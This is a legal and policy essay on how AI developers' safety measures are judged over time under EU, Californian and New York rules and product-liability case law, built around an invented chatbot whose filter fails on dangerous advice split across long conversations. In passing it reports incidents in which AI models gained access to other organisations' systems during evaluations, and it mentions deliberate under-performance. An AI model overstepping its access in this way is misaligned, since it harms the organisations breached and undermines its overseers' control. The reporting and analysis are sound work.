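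At a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office also discussed clauses that let a developer weaken its safety measures because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. It said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

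Guidance is quicker to change than the Code, and signatories can respond to it before it becomes a rule. But a developer that disagrees with guidance can still cite the original text, and the phrase "exceptional circumstances" also needs interpreting.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that serve as safety components in regulated products. These systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The developer must also run a risk management process throughout the system's life and regularly review that process.

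"Generally acknowledged" is a less demanding standard than the Code's "forefront". A method in one new paper would rarely qualify, because other experts need time to test and accept it. In the hypothetical case, the developer could argue in September 2027 that the prototype filter was not yet generally acknowledged. The developer would have more trouble arguing this about the weakness if other researchers had confirmed it by then.

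The EU has also postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Systems already in service by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring system that was in service before the deadline without having to follow these rules, even after researchers had found a serious flaw in it. The exception could also discourage a major redesign, since that would bring the system under the rules.

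### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

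The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must also say when the developer will update it, including any events that trigger an update. The developer chooses those events. A developer that lists new research on jailbreaks has to act on the May paper in the way its framework describes, while one that lists only its own model releases could wait for the next annual review.

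SB 53 gives the state little power to judge whether a safety measure is good enough. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as when a company ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. From 2027, another state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year so that it keeps covering the right developers, but these recommendations don't address which filters developers should use.

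New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law and requires developers to publish a framework and review it annually. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services to examine frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

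| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer reviews | Safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Scheduled review | Framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every six, with exceptions | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Does new research trigger a review? | Yes, if it gives reasonable grounds for doubt | Only if the developer's framework says so | Only if the developer's framework says so |
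| Main yardstick | Often at least the state of the art | Recognised standards and industry best practice | Recognised standards and industry best practice |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney general | New oversight office and attorney general |

Both state laws concern catastrophic risks. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither law would have required a better filter for the user who asked about her medicines.

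The federal government may also try to stop states from enforcing such laws. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

### Developers define best practice

All these rules depend partly on what developers already do. Under the Code, a method becomes best practice when the developers of these models accept it, and the American laws refer to industry consensus. If every developer keeps testing filters with single messages, that test can remain best practice even after researchers have shown its weakness. A standard based on industry practice would have excused the corn-picker makers in *Hillrichs*.

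The Code handles this better than the state laws because its definition of the state of the art goes beyond best practice and includes research. Outside researchers can therefore raise the standard without the industry's agreement. But the developer makes the initial judgment about whether a paper represents the forefront of research, whether its own filter is still appropriate, and how much risk is acceptable. CSET notes that developers must set their risk levels in advance, so they can't simply loosen them when a release is due, though they can still change them by revising the framework earlier.

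The phrase "reasonable grounds" also allows for delay. A developer that disliked the May paper's implications could object that the researchers tested different filters, used unusually persistent questioners, or had not replicated their result, and any of these objections might be right. The AI Office can still decide that the grounds were reasonable even if the developer dismissed them. The harder problem is that the Office may never learn that the developer considered the paper and decided to do nothing.

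In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain similarly argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The Commission learned about some of the 2026 incidents from journalists, which supports the organisations' argument.

The Commission is building some of that capacity. It is working on secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It also has a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The drafters had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow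 frontier developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the pace and resourcing of enforcement were still being criticized.

The public can check even less, because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public might never find out whether a developer had acted on the May paper.

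### The case for flexible wording

The drafters had good reasons not to write specific tests and filters into the Code. A rule that named one filter would discourage developers from looking for a better one. The Code's recitals call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge" and say that developers should be able to use an alternative that is at least as safe and more efficient. They also encourage safety measures that block dangerous biology without blocking useful medical research.

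Specific rules can also go out of date quickly. If the Code had required filters to stop 99% of dangerous single messages, the developer in the invented case would have passed in September, and the rule would not have required it to spend anything on whole-conversation tests. In a real example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The drafters thought this threshold might have been suitable when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers.

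Flexible wording can be stricter than a detailed rule, because a company cannot comply by following the letter while ignoring an obvious danger. The recitals require readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a developer that kept running a discredited test would have trouble defending itself.

This defence is persuasive for the choice of test or filter, but less so for timing and records. The Code already sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents without prescribing any technology: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. For new research, developers have only a "reasonable amount of time" to respond, starting when they themselves conclude that it matters.

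Developers must already keep track of key decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods to the AI Office. But they can compile much of this material when the Office asks for it, which makes it harder to know what they thought at the time. The Code could instead give them a fixed period to decide whether a significant finding applies to their models, and require a dated explanation if they decide it does not. In the invented case, the developer could still have chosen its own filter, but before September it would have had to explain in writing why it was keeping the old one.

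## Should a safety measure be judged by what was known when it was adopted?

A written explanation from the summer of 2027 would help the court in the invented case, but the judge would still have to decide which date's knowledge to hold the developer to. Using January's knowledge seems fair, because nobody can act on research that doesn't exist yet. But under that standard, a developer may be better off learning less.

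### The hospital and the invisible cracks

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. The spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal considered whether the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, or the hospital's other staff had been negligent.

A safety measure had caused the harm. The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules that were not sterile on the outside, so a needle that touched the glass could carry an infection into the spine. Graham's senior colleague had begun storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and after thinking it over, Graham did the same. He knew that phenol would be very dangerous in the anaesthetic, so he examined every ampoule for cracks. He did not know that phenol could seep through cracks too fine to see.

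Some other hospitals dyed the disinfectant a deep colour, which would have made a leak obvious. Graham had never heard of this. American publications had mentioned colouring, but the only British paper traced on storing ampoules in disinfectant did not mention a deep dye. Lord Justice Somervell reasoned that Graham would surely have asked for the dye if he had known it might protect his patients, since he only had to tell a nurse to add it.

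The court found no negligence, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know about invisible cracks. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to them in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He also worried that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would put their own safety ahead of their patients' good and become reluctant to try anything new.

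But Denning said that hospitals that kept storing ampoules this way after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found them negligent. *Roe* is therefore as compatible with a continuing standard as with a time-of-adoption standard, since the warning came only after the men were hurt. The fairness argument is that people should not be blamed for what they could not have known, which does not justify ignoring what they learn later, while they can still change the measure.

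Graham could not rely on his personal ignorance either, because Lord Justice Morris judged him by what he knew or reasonably should have known, taking account of the medical literature of the time.

### The asbestos manufacturers

The two men in *Roe* received no compensation. Denning acknowledged that it was natural to feel they should, but he thought compensating them would do too much harm to medicine. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court gave much more weight to the injured person's loss. It refused to let asbestos manufacturers argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products.

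According to the Environmental Law Reporter's 1983 digest of *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp*, the law would treat the manufacturers as knowing about the danger, regardless of whether scientists could have discovered it at the time. The only question at trial would be whether a warning would have made the product safer without making it less useful.

The court's main reason was that somebody has to bear the cost of the illness, and manufacturers can spread it by raising prices while a sick worker can't. The court also wanted to spare juries a confusing argument about what science could have discovered decades earlier. These reasons hardly conflict with Denning's, because he was asking whether Graham deserved blame and the New Jersey court was asking who should pay. Under *Beshada*, a manufacturer that did everything right can still have to pay, much as an insurer does.

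But an insurer estimates a risk before it sets a price, and nobody can estimate a risk that is unknown. In the invented case, the developer could not have included the cost of the filter's failure in its January prices, so it would have to recover that cost from later customers or from its shareholders. *Beshada* still spreads the loss, but partly onto people who had nothing to do with the product that caused it.

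Asbestos is also a doubtful example of an unknowable danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court noted that a federal judge in Texas had dated the industry's knowledge to as early as the mid-1930s. The manufacturers might well have lost under a less severe rule. The court didn't have to decide that, because it was deciding only whether they could raise the defence.

### The drug company's letter

In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the case of the antibiotic that discoloured a girl's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court kept strict liability for drug companies but would no longer assume they knew of unknowable dangers. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing", it wrote. The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it.

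The distinction is not very convincing. The court mentioned drugs vital to health and remarked that the asbestos manufacturers may have had early warnings after all. If they did, they would have lost under *Feldman* too, and the harsher rule would have been unnecessary. New Jersey still uses that rule for asbestos. According to the clerk's summary of *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc.* (2020), the New Jersey Supreme Court again treated companies as knowing about the danger. The companies had made or sold equipment that needed replacement asbestos parts.

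*Feldman* also explains why a hospital and a manufacturer may deserve different rules. New Jersey had already exempted doctors, dentists and some non-profit health providers from strict liability, including in a case about blood that carried a hepatitis virus nobody could detect. The court thought their services too important to public health to burden with strict liability. Drug companies make important products too, but they sell them for profit and do not exercise professional judgment about each patient. On that reasoning, a company that sells access to a chatbot resembles the drug company more than it does Dr Graham.

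The excuse in *Feldman* is narrow. A manufacturer has to know what an expert in its field would know, and may have to run its own tests. At least where public health is at stake, it may also have to seek out information about how people use its product. Complaints also count as information if enough doctors or customers make them. The manufacturer has to prove that it could not reasonably have obtained the knowledge. The New Jersey Supreme Court placed this burden on the manufacturer because the manufacturer is the expert, often tests its own products, and sold the drug for profit.

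The girl took the antibiotic from about September 1960 until the end of 1963, but the trial judge had asked only what the company should have known in 1960. The Supreme Court called this an error. On 16 November 1962, months before the doctors' complaints of 1963, the company had written to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drugs regulator, to propose a warning about discoloured teeth for all its drugs of this type. The FDA at first saw too little evidence to include this particular drug, and the warning did not appear on it until December 1963. The court concluded that the company knew enough by mid-November 1962 to warn doctors and had not shown that any regulation prevented it from doing so.

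The court ordered a new trial. Even if a jury excused the company for the early years, it would have to pay for any damage the drug added after the company knew of the risk. This applies a continuing standard to a single patient. The same standard could divide a chatbot developer's liability across many users. If it learned of the risk in between, the developer could owe nothing to somebody hurt in February and full compensation to somebody hurt in September by the same filter.

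For claims of defective design, the Florida Statutes' *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (2025) requires judges and juries to consider the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer made the product, "not at the time of loss or injury". This rule suits a lawnmower, which leaves the factory on a particular day. It is harder to apply to a hosted chatbot, because the developer could be said to have made it when it was first released or to remake it with every update.

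### Judging a decision after the accident

A judge who tries to assess a safety measure by what was known when it was adopted already knows what happened afterward. People tend to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked some people to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. People who knew about the flood were more likely to think the city should have taken the precaution. Telling them to beware of hindsight made no significant difference.

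If courts behave the same way, a time-of-adoption standard is harsher in practice than on paper. A court would officially judge the developer by what was known in January, but would be partly influenced by what was known in 2029. Unlike a short written exercise, though, a real trial lets lawyers call experts to describe what people knew at the time, as the hospital did in *Roe*. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog series critical of *Beshada*, describes an asbestos case in which the injured side gave up the benefit of that ruling and tried to prove negligence. The jury found for the manufacturer, although asbestos was by then widely known to be dangerous. One verdict is weak evidence, and the jury may have had other reasons.

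Some of the change in people's estimates is also rational, because an accident is evidence about the risk. Suppose that in January the developer thinks its filter has either a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a serious injury within the year, and considers the two equally likely. Its best estimate of the risk is 10.5%. If an injury then happens, the probability that the 20% figure was correct rises from 50% to about 95%, and the best estimate of the original risk rises to about 19%. A judge in 2029 would therefore be right to say that the filter was probably quite dangerous all along, but it would be a mistake to hold the developer to 19% when the January evidence supported only 10.5%.

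This mistake matters only when it changes the judge's decision. If a precaution was worth taking at a risk of 10.5%, the developer should have taken it, and the judge would decide correctly with either figure.

### When a developer gains by not looking

Graham had no reason to suspect invisible cracks, and nothing suggests that he avoided finding out. An AI developer might have reason to suspect a risk and decide not to investigate it. If the developer is liable only for what it actually knew, not investigating can be the cheapest choice.

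Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its filter has a serious weakness. Research costing $2 million would show whether it does. If the weakness exists and the developer doesn't fix it, users will suffer $50 million worth of harm. A better filter costs $5 million and would prevent all of that harm.

| What the developer does | Expected cost to everyone | What the developer pays if liable only for what it knew | What it pays if liable for what it should have found, or in hindsight |
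|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Installs the better filter at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Does the research, then installs the filter if needed | 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 | 3 | 3 |

Research produces the best total outcome. But a developer that is liable only for what it knew saves 3 by skipping the research, while its users face an expected loss of 10. Under either of the other rules, doing nothing costs the developer 10, so it does the research.

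In a 1992 analysis, the economist Steven Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to investigate a risk when the investigation is worth its cost. Negligence liability can do the same if courts also ask whether the company should have investigated.

The zero in the table depends on a very narrow idea of knowledge. The developer may not know that the weakness exists, but it knows there is a 20% chance. Since a filter costing 5 would prevent an expected loss of 10, a careful developer would install it even if research were impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the same reasoning when they took precautions against dangers they could not rule out. A court could therefore find the developer negligent for ignoring a suspicion. The injured person would have to prove that the developer had one, so a developer that wants to stay ignorant will try not to put its suspicions in writing.

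If the costs stay the same, research is worthwhile only when the chance of a weakness is between about 4% and 60%. Below that range, doing nothing is cheapest, and above it the developer should install the better filter straight away. Research also stops being the best choice if it costs more than 4, or if the filter costs less than 2.5. The dye in *Roe* cost almost nothing, so anyone who had suspected invisible cracks should have used it without doing research first. In all of these situations, even a developer facing hindsight liability would rightly skip the research.

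Liability can also fail to produce research that would be worth doing. The 10 in the last column holds only if every injured user sues and wins. If fewer than three in ten losses are compensated, the developer expects to pay less than 3, and skipping the research is again cheaper. The same happens if the developer owns less than 15, because it can't pay out more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect injured people to have trouble proving that an AI product caused their harm, so it would not be surprising if fewer than three in ten losses were compensated.

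After release, heavier liability can even make a developer less willing to fix a problem. Replacing a chatbot's filter in May may alert people who were hurt in March and had never blamed the chatbot. Under a hindsight standard, the developer would owe them compensation, and the more it owed, the more it would gain by keeping quiet. A continuing standard weakens this motive because the developer isn't liable for the March injuries if nobody could have known about the weakness by then. It can therefore admit the problem in May without paying for every earlier injury.

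### Evidence that only the developer has

A developer's choice not to look matters less when other people can look instead. In *Feldman*, a Columbia University professor was among those who reported stained teeth in patients taking antibiotics of the same family. University researchers can also test a released AI model, as they did in the invented case, but they don't have access to much of the evidence. The developer has the training records, unreleased versions, internal incident logs and users' conversations.

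Under a rule based on actual knowledge, a developer's responsibilities can depend on whether it decides to look. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its test records and found that its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, which it had not previously recognised. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have new responsibilities only because it searched. It searched anyway and published what it found, so liability is evidently not the only thing that motivates a developer. However, Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

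OpenAI's experience shows that it can also be hard to decide what a company knows. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the people who let the evaluations resume lacked evidence that one of the company's teams had. If the law counted only what the decision-makers knew, a company could protect itself by keeping them badly informed. Under *Feldman*, the test is what information the manufacturer could reasonably obtain, and a company would struggle to argue that it could not obtain a report from its own staff.

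In the invented case, this reasoning could move the crucial date to before the May paper. The chatbot runs on the developer's servers, which may hold every conversation since January. Staff could have sampled long medical conversations and checked whether the filter had missed dangerous advice given in pieces. If that would have revealed the weakness by March, the developer should have known about it two months before the paper came out.

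There are good reasons not to treat a developer as knowing what is in every conversation it stores. People tell chatbots about their illnesses in confidence, and many would object to staff reading what they wrote. A developer might promise to delete conversations after a few days, which protects its users but destroys evidence of the filter's failures. Automated checks would reduce the intrusion, but the developer would first have to know roughly what to look for.

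### A duty to investigate

People who favour a time-of-adoption standard can reply that it need not excuse avoidable ignorance, because a court can ask what the developer would have known in January if it had investigated properly. The courts in *Borel* and *Feldman* took this approach, and the European test is similarly objective. In the worked example, doing nothing costs the developer as much under a duty to investigate as under hindsight liability, so the developer does the research.

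The duty has an advantage over hindsight liability because it protects a developer that investigates properly and finds nothing, even if someone later discovers a danger that nobody could have found at the time. The developer therefore has a reason to do the research and keep careful records of it. It also has less reason to hold back a useful product because of dangers it cannot estimate, which was part of Denning's concern.

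The objection that the developer did not know about the weakness succeeds only if the standard depends on what the developer actually knew. But no investigation took place here, so a court has no results to rely on. Someone has to show which test the developer should have run, that it would have revealed the weakness, and that the result would have come early enough to prevent the injury.

In *Feldman*, the girl's expert thought the company should have started investigating in 1956, when the study of mice appeared. The company's expert answered that the drug was not on sale until 1959, that permanent teeth developing then would take another two and a half years to come through, and that only controlled studies of many patients could have settled the question. On this view, the company would have had no stained permanent teeth to examine until 1961 or 1962, even if it had started looking on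 the first day of sales.

The court reduced this difficulty by requiring less certainty for a warning. It cited cases and FDA policy under which a company should warn of a hazard once there is significant evidence for it, without waiting for definitive studies, which can take years. The same approach would suit AI research, where a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months and the models change before it is published. Weak evidence might be enough to require a developer to warn users or limit what a chatbot discusses, even if it would not justify a new filter.

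### Which test should the developer have run?

In January 2027, testing the filter on long conversations was one possibility among many, though by 2029 it will seem an obvious thing to have done. The filter might also have failed on questions in Welsh, photographs of pill bottles, misspelt drug names, or users who claimed to be nurses.

Suppose the worked example had twenty possible weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of being real, instead of one with a 20% chance. Each needs its own test costing 2, and each would cause harm of 50 if real. The expected harm is still 10, but testing for everything would cost 40. No single test is worth running, because each costs 2 and the expected harm from the weakness it looks for is only 0.5. But once one of the twenty has injured somebody, the court sees a test costing 2 that would have prevented a harm of 50. Hindsight can therefore still bias the court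 even when it sincerely tries to judge by what was known in January.

The developer would still be wrong to do nothing. A broad precaution costing 5, such as refusing to discuss doses at all, is worth taking if it covers all twenty weaknesses. When a developer can't tell where its filter will fail, it may be better to criticize the developer for relying too much on the filter than for missing one particular test.

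The scale of an investigation is just as hard to judge. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed one of the four incidents, so it looks inadequate now. Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on why Anthropic chose the transcripts it searched, what resources a wider search would have required, and how urgently it needed an answer. An outsider would have trouble establishing this without the company's records.

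This is the best argument for making the developer prove its case, as in *Feldman*. Denning took a similar view in *Roe*. He thought the hospital and Graham had to explain what had happened, because the patients had been unconscious and could not know. The hospital and Graham called leading specialists, who worked out how the phenol had got in. In the worked example, a duty to investigate changes the developer's choice only if injured users succeed more than three times in ten, which is more likely if the developer has to open its files.

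The burden can also be unfair to a careful developer. The developer would have to show that no reasonable investigation would have found the weakness, and somebody can always think of one more test. A record from January could protect the developer by listing the weaknesses it considered, the tests it ran, and its reasons for leaving out other tests. A court could then judge the developer's actual decision by the information the developer had at the time.

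But the same record could help an injured user, whose lawyer would want the jury to see an entry such as "long conversations: possible problem, not tested." Developers therefore have a reason not to write such lists unless the law requires them or limits how lawyers can use them. A legislature could go further and give some protection from liability to companies that study their products both before and after release. It would then have to decide how much study is enough, as a court does after an injury, but without knowing which test would turn out to matter.

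## When does the state-of-the-art defence protect a developer in the EU and the UK?

Under the development risks defence in European law, a manufacturer is not liable for harm from a defective product if it proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The defence does not depend on how much research the manufacturer did, so a company that did none can use it, and even a company that did a lot can lose it because of one paper its staff never read.

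The defence began as a political compromise. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces it to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations. A 1976 proposal for a European law would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could detect. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting them from liability for such defects. The directive passed in 1985 included the exemption but let each country opt out of it. Its 2024 replacement keeps the defence and still allows opt-outs.

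### Whose knowledge counts

Liability under both directives is strict, so an injured person only has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If she proves all three, the manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves the development risks defence.

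The leading case on the defence is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1997. The British statute refers to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could win by showing that its competitors would have missed the defect too. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way. But the court described a demanding test. As Izquierdo Grau explains, it is objective, so neither the particular producer's circumstances nor industry practice matters. The producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge that was accessible at the time.

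Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained accessibility by comparing two researchers. One works at an American university and publishes in English in an international journal. The other does similar work in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese in a local journal. Tesauro thought it would be unrealistic and unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian paper. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation now makes it much harder to excuse not knowing about such a paper. The May paper in the invented case would be accessible as soon as the researchers put it online.

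This test is stricter than the one Dr Graham faced in *Roe*. American publications had already mentioned colouring the disinfectant, and a manufacturer relying on the development risks defence could not have dismissed them on the ground that British anaesthetists hadn't read them.

Unpublished knowledge is usually not accessible. AISI kept its February 2026 estimate of progress in hacking internal until May, so a company without inside access could hardly have relied on it in March. But if a developer's own staff have found a defect, the developer will struggle to prove that nobody could have found it, even if the results were unpublished.

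Tesauro also thought that one isolated warning could defeat the defence, because the risk is then foreseeable to a manufacturer that could have read it. On that view, the developer could not dismiss the May paper just because nobody had replicated it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the lack of replication might at least delay an update. Tesauro's opinion as Advocate General does not bind later courts, which may want more than a single speculative remark. A paper that demonstrates the failure on working filters would be much harder to ignore.

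### Discoverable, even if nobody had discovered it

The defence depends on what people could have discovered, and a defect can be discoverable long before anyone finds it. The May researchers had long conversations with chatbots and checked the answers, which may have required little more than patience. If any competent team could have done that in January, a court could find that the defect was already discoverable then, and the developer would lose the defence even without the paper.

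The developer could reply that it had no reason to choose this test over hundreds of others. That is a good answer in a negligence case, where the court considers what a reasonable company would have done. It is much weaker here, because the wording of the defence contains nothing about cost or reasonable effort. A developer has a better case if finding the defect required a method that did not yet exist, such as a reliable way to detect deliberate under-performance from a model's internal activity.

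A court might still soften the test. Taken literally, it would mean the defence rarely protected software developers, because someone could find almost any fault by trying the right input. To keep the defence useful, a judge could require the developer to show only that existing research gave no indication of where to look. Until courts decide this point, the developer can't safely assume that the lack of published research in January protects it.

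### Known dangers that nobody can detect

Sometimes a manufacturer knows that a danger exists but can't tell which individual products are affected. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in the English High Court after receiving blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no screening test for it.

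Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had not been told about the risk. The development risks defence failed because it covered only unknown risks, and this one was known, even though nobody could detect it in a particular bag. He drew on a 1995 German decision about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler could not find every such crack, but it knew that bottles could have them.

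Other courts have been more willing to accept the defence. In 1999 an Amsterdam court, applying the same European rule as the English court, accepted it for blood that carried HIV, because the donor had caught the virus so recently that no test could yet detect it.

Under Burton's approach, much depends for an AI developer on how a court describes the defect. The developer in the invented case knew in January that its filter was imperfect, because 50 of the 5,000 dangerous messages had got through. If the defect is that the filter sometimes misses dangerous advice, it was known from the start, and the chatbot resembles the infected blood. If the defect is instead that the filter can't recognise advice given in pieces, nobody had described it before May.

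The narrower description seems closer to the blood case, where the doctors knew about a particular infection and not only that medical treatment can go wrong. A very broad description would also remove the defence for every product whose manufacturer knows it is imperfect. However, the developer can't make the description so narrow that it includes the exact words of the user's forty messages, because then every injury would come from a new defect.

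### How long new research counts

The 1985 directive set a time-of-adoption standard for this defence, because it referred to knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11 of the European Union's 2024 directive refers to knowledge when the manufacturer released the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control while it can supply software updates, so a developer controls a hosted chatbot for as long as it offers the service.

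Because of the word "or", a developer could argue that it only has to satisfy one half of the sentence, and so escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect in January. That would bring back the time-of-adoption standard. But recital 52, in the directive's preamble, mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer has to show the defect was undiscoverable throughout that period.

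An injured person could go further and argue that knowledge from any part of the developer's period of control counts. If the developer is still running the chatbot in 2029, that period has not ended. Someone hurt in March 2027 could then rely on the May paper, although it appeared two months after her injury, and the developer would be judged with hindsight.

The most sensible interpretation counts only knowledge available up to the time of the injury. If later knowledge also counted, the defence would almost never help the developer of a hosted model, because somebody has usually discovered the defect by the time of a trial. The preamble justifies the defence as a fair sharing of risk, which would make little sense if the defence could hardly ever succeed. This interpretation would give Europe a continuing standard for hosted AI, but the directive is too new for any court to have confirmed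 the interpretation.

### Updates and missing updates

Under a separate defence, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 of the 2024 directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

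Suppose the chatbot's filter stopped every known attack in January, and in June somebody invented a jailbreak using a new kind of attack. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe when it came out. It could still use the development risks defence for an injury on the day the jailbreak first appeared, because the exception for updates does not apply to it. By September, after the jailbreak had circulated for three months, that defence would probably fail too.

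In the original case, the filter had the gap from the start, and only the knowledge of it changed. The rule on missing updates therefore adds little to the user's claim. She can rely on the defect that existed in January and use the May paper to defeat the development risks defence.

The preamble to the EU directive states that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. The developer therefore breaches no duty under the directive by not updating the filter, whereas a signatory to the EU Code has promised to reassess its measures. The developer becomes liable under the directive only if the filter harms someone.

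A developer can still have control of a downloaded model after losing the power to change each copy, because a company that can publish a corrected version is still able to supply updates. New research may therefore count against it. The preamble makes an exception where a person fails to install an available update, and a court may reduce that person's compensation if they were careless. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

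A large enough change to the chatbot also resets the release date. Under the preamble to the EU directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly released when it is modified, including when an AI system changes through continuous learning. If the developer gave the chatbot an unforeseen new function in June that increased the danger, the May paper would count even if the court looked only at knowledge on the date of release. Replacing the filter with a better one would probably not reset the date, because a substantial modification under the directive must create a new hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk.

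### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim under the 2024 directive, although an insurer or heir can take over a person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The user who ended up in hospital qualifies. Hugging Face could not have claimed for the attack on its systems, because it is a company. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim on their own, although other laws may cover them.

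A developer cannot limit this liability in its terms of service. The injured person normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

If the user makes a plausible case, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant documents. The preamble to the EU directive extends this to documents the developer has to compile for the purpose. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works inside.

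These rules could also produce evidence about the development risks defence. The developer's messages from the spring of 2027 might show that an employee had already noticed the problem in long conversations. The developer has to prove the defence, so gaps in its records mostly hurt its own case.

The directive originally covered products released after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to apply to those released before that date, so neither covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the starting point to "after 8 December".

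### The chatbot under the old and new directives

Suppose the developer had released the chatbot on 1 December 2026 instead of in January 2027, with everything else unchanged. The 1985 directive would apply, and the user would first have to show that a hosted chatbot is a product. The directive covers movable goods and electricity but does not mention software, so whether software counts has long been disputed. If she succeeded, the court would judge the defence by what was known in December, and the May paper would come too late to help her. She might still sue for negligence over the four months in which the developer did nothing.

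With the January release, the 2024 directive applies and a hosted AI system clearly counts as a product. The developer can still argue that the system's output is information, which the directive's preamble excludes, as it does the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it contained harmful health advice. Its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes.

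The user would answer that the defect is in the AI system's filter, and that the words it let through are only how that defect caused harm. The preamble supports her by stating that a manufacturer should remain liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour, which a newspaper column cannot do. Her argument is probably the better one, but a developer can still contest a claim about advice before it matters what was known and when.

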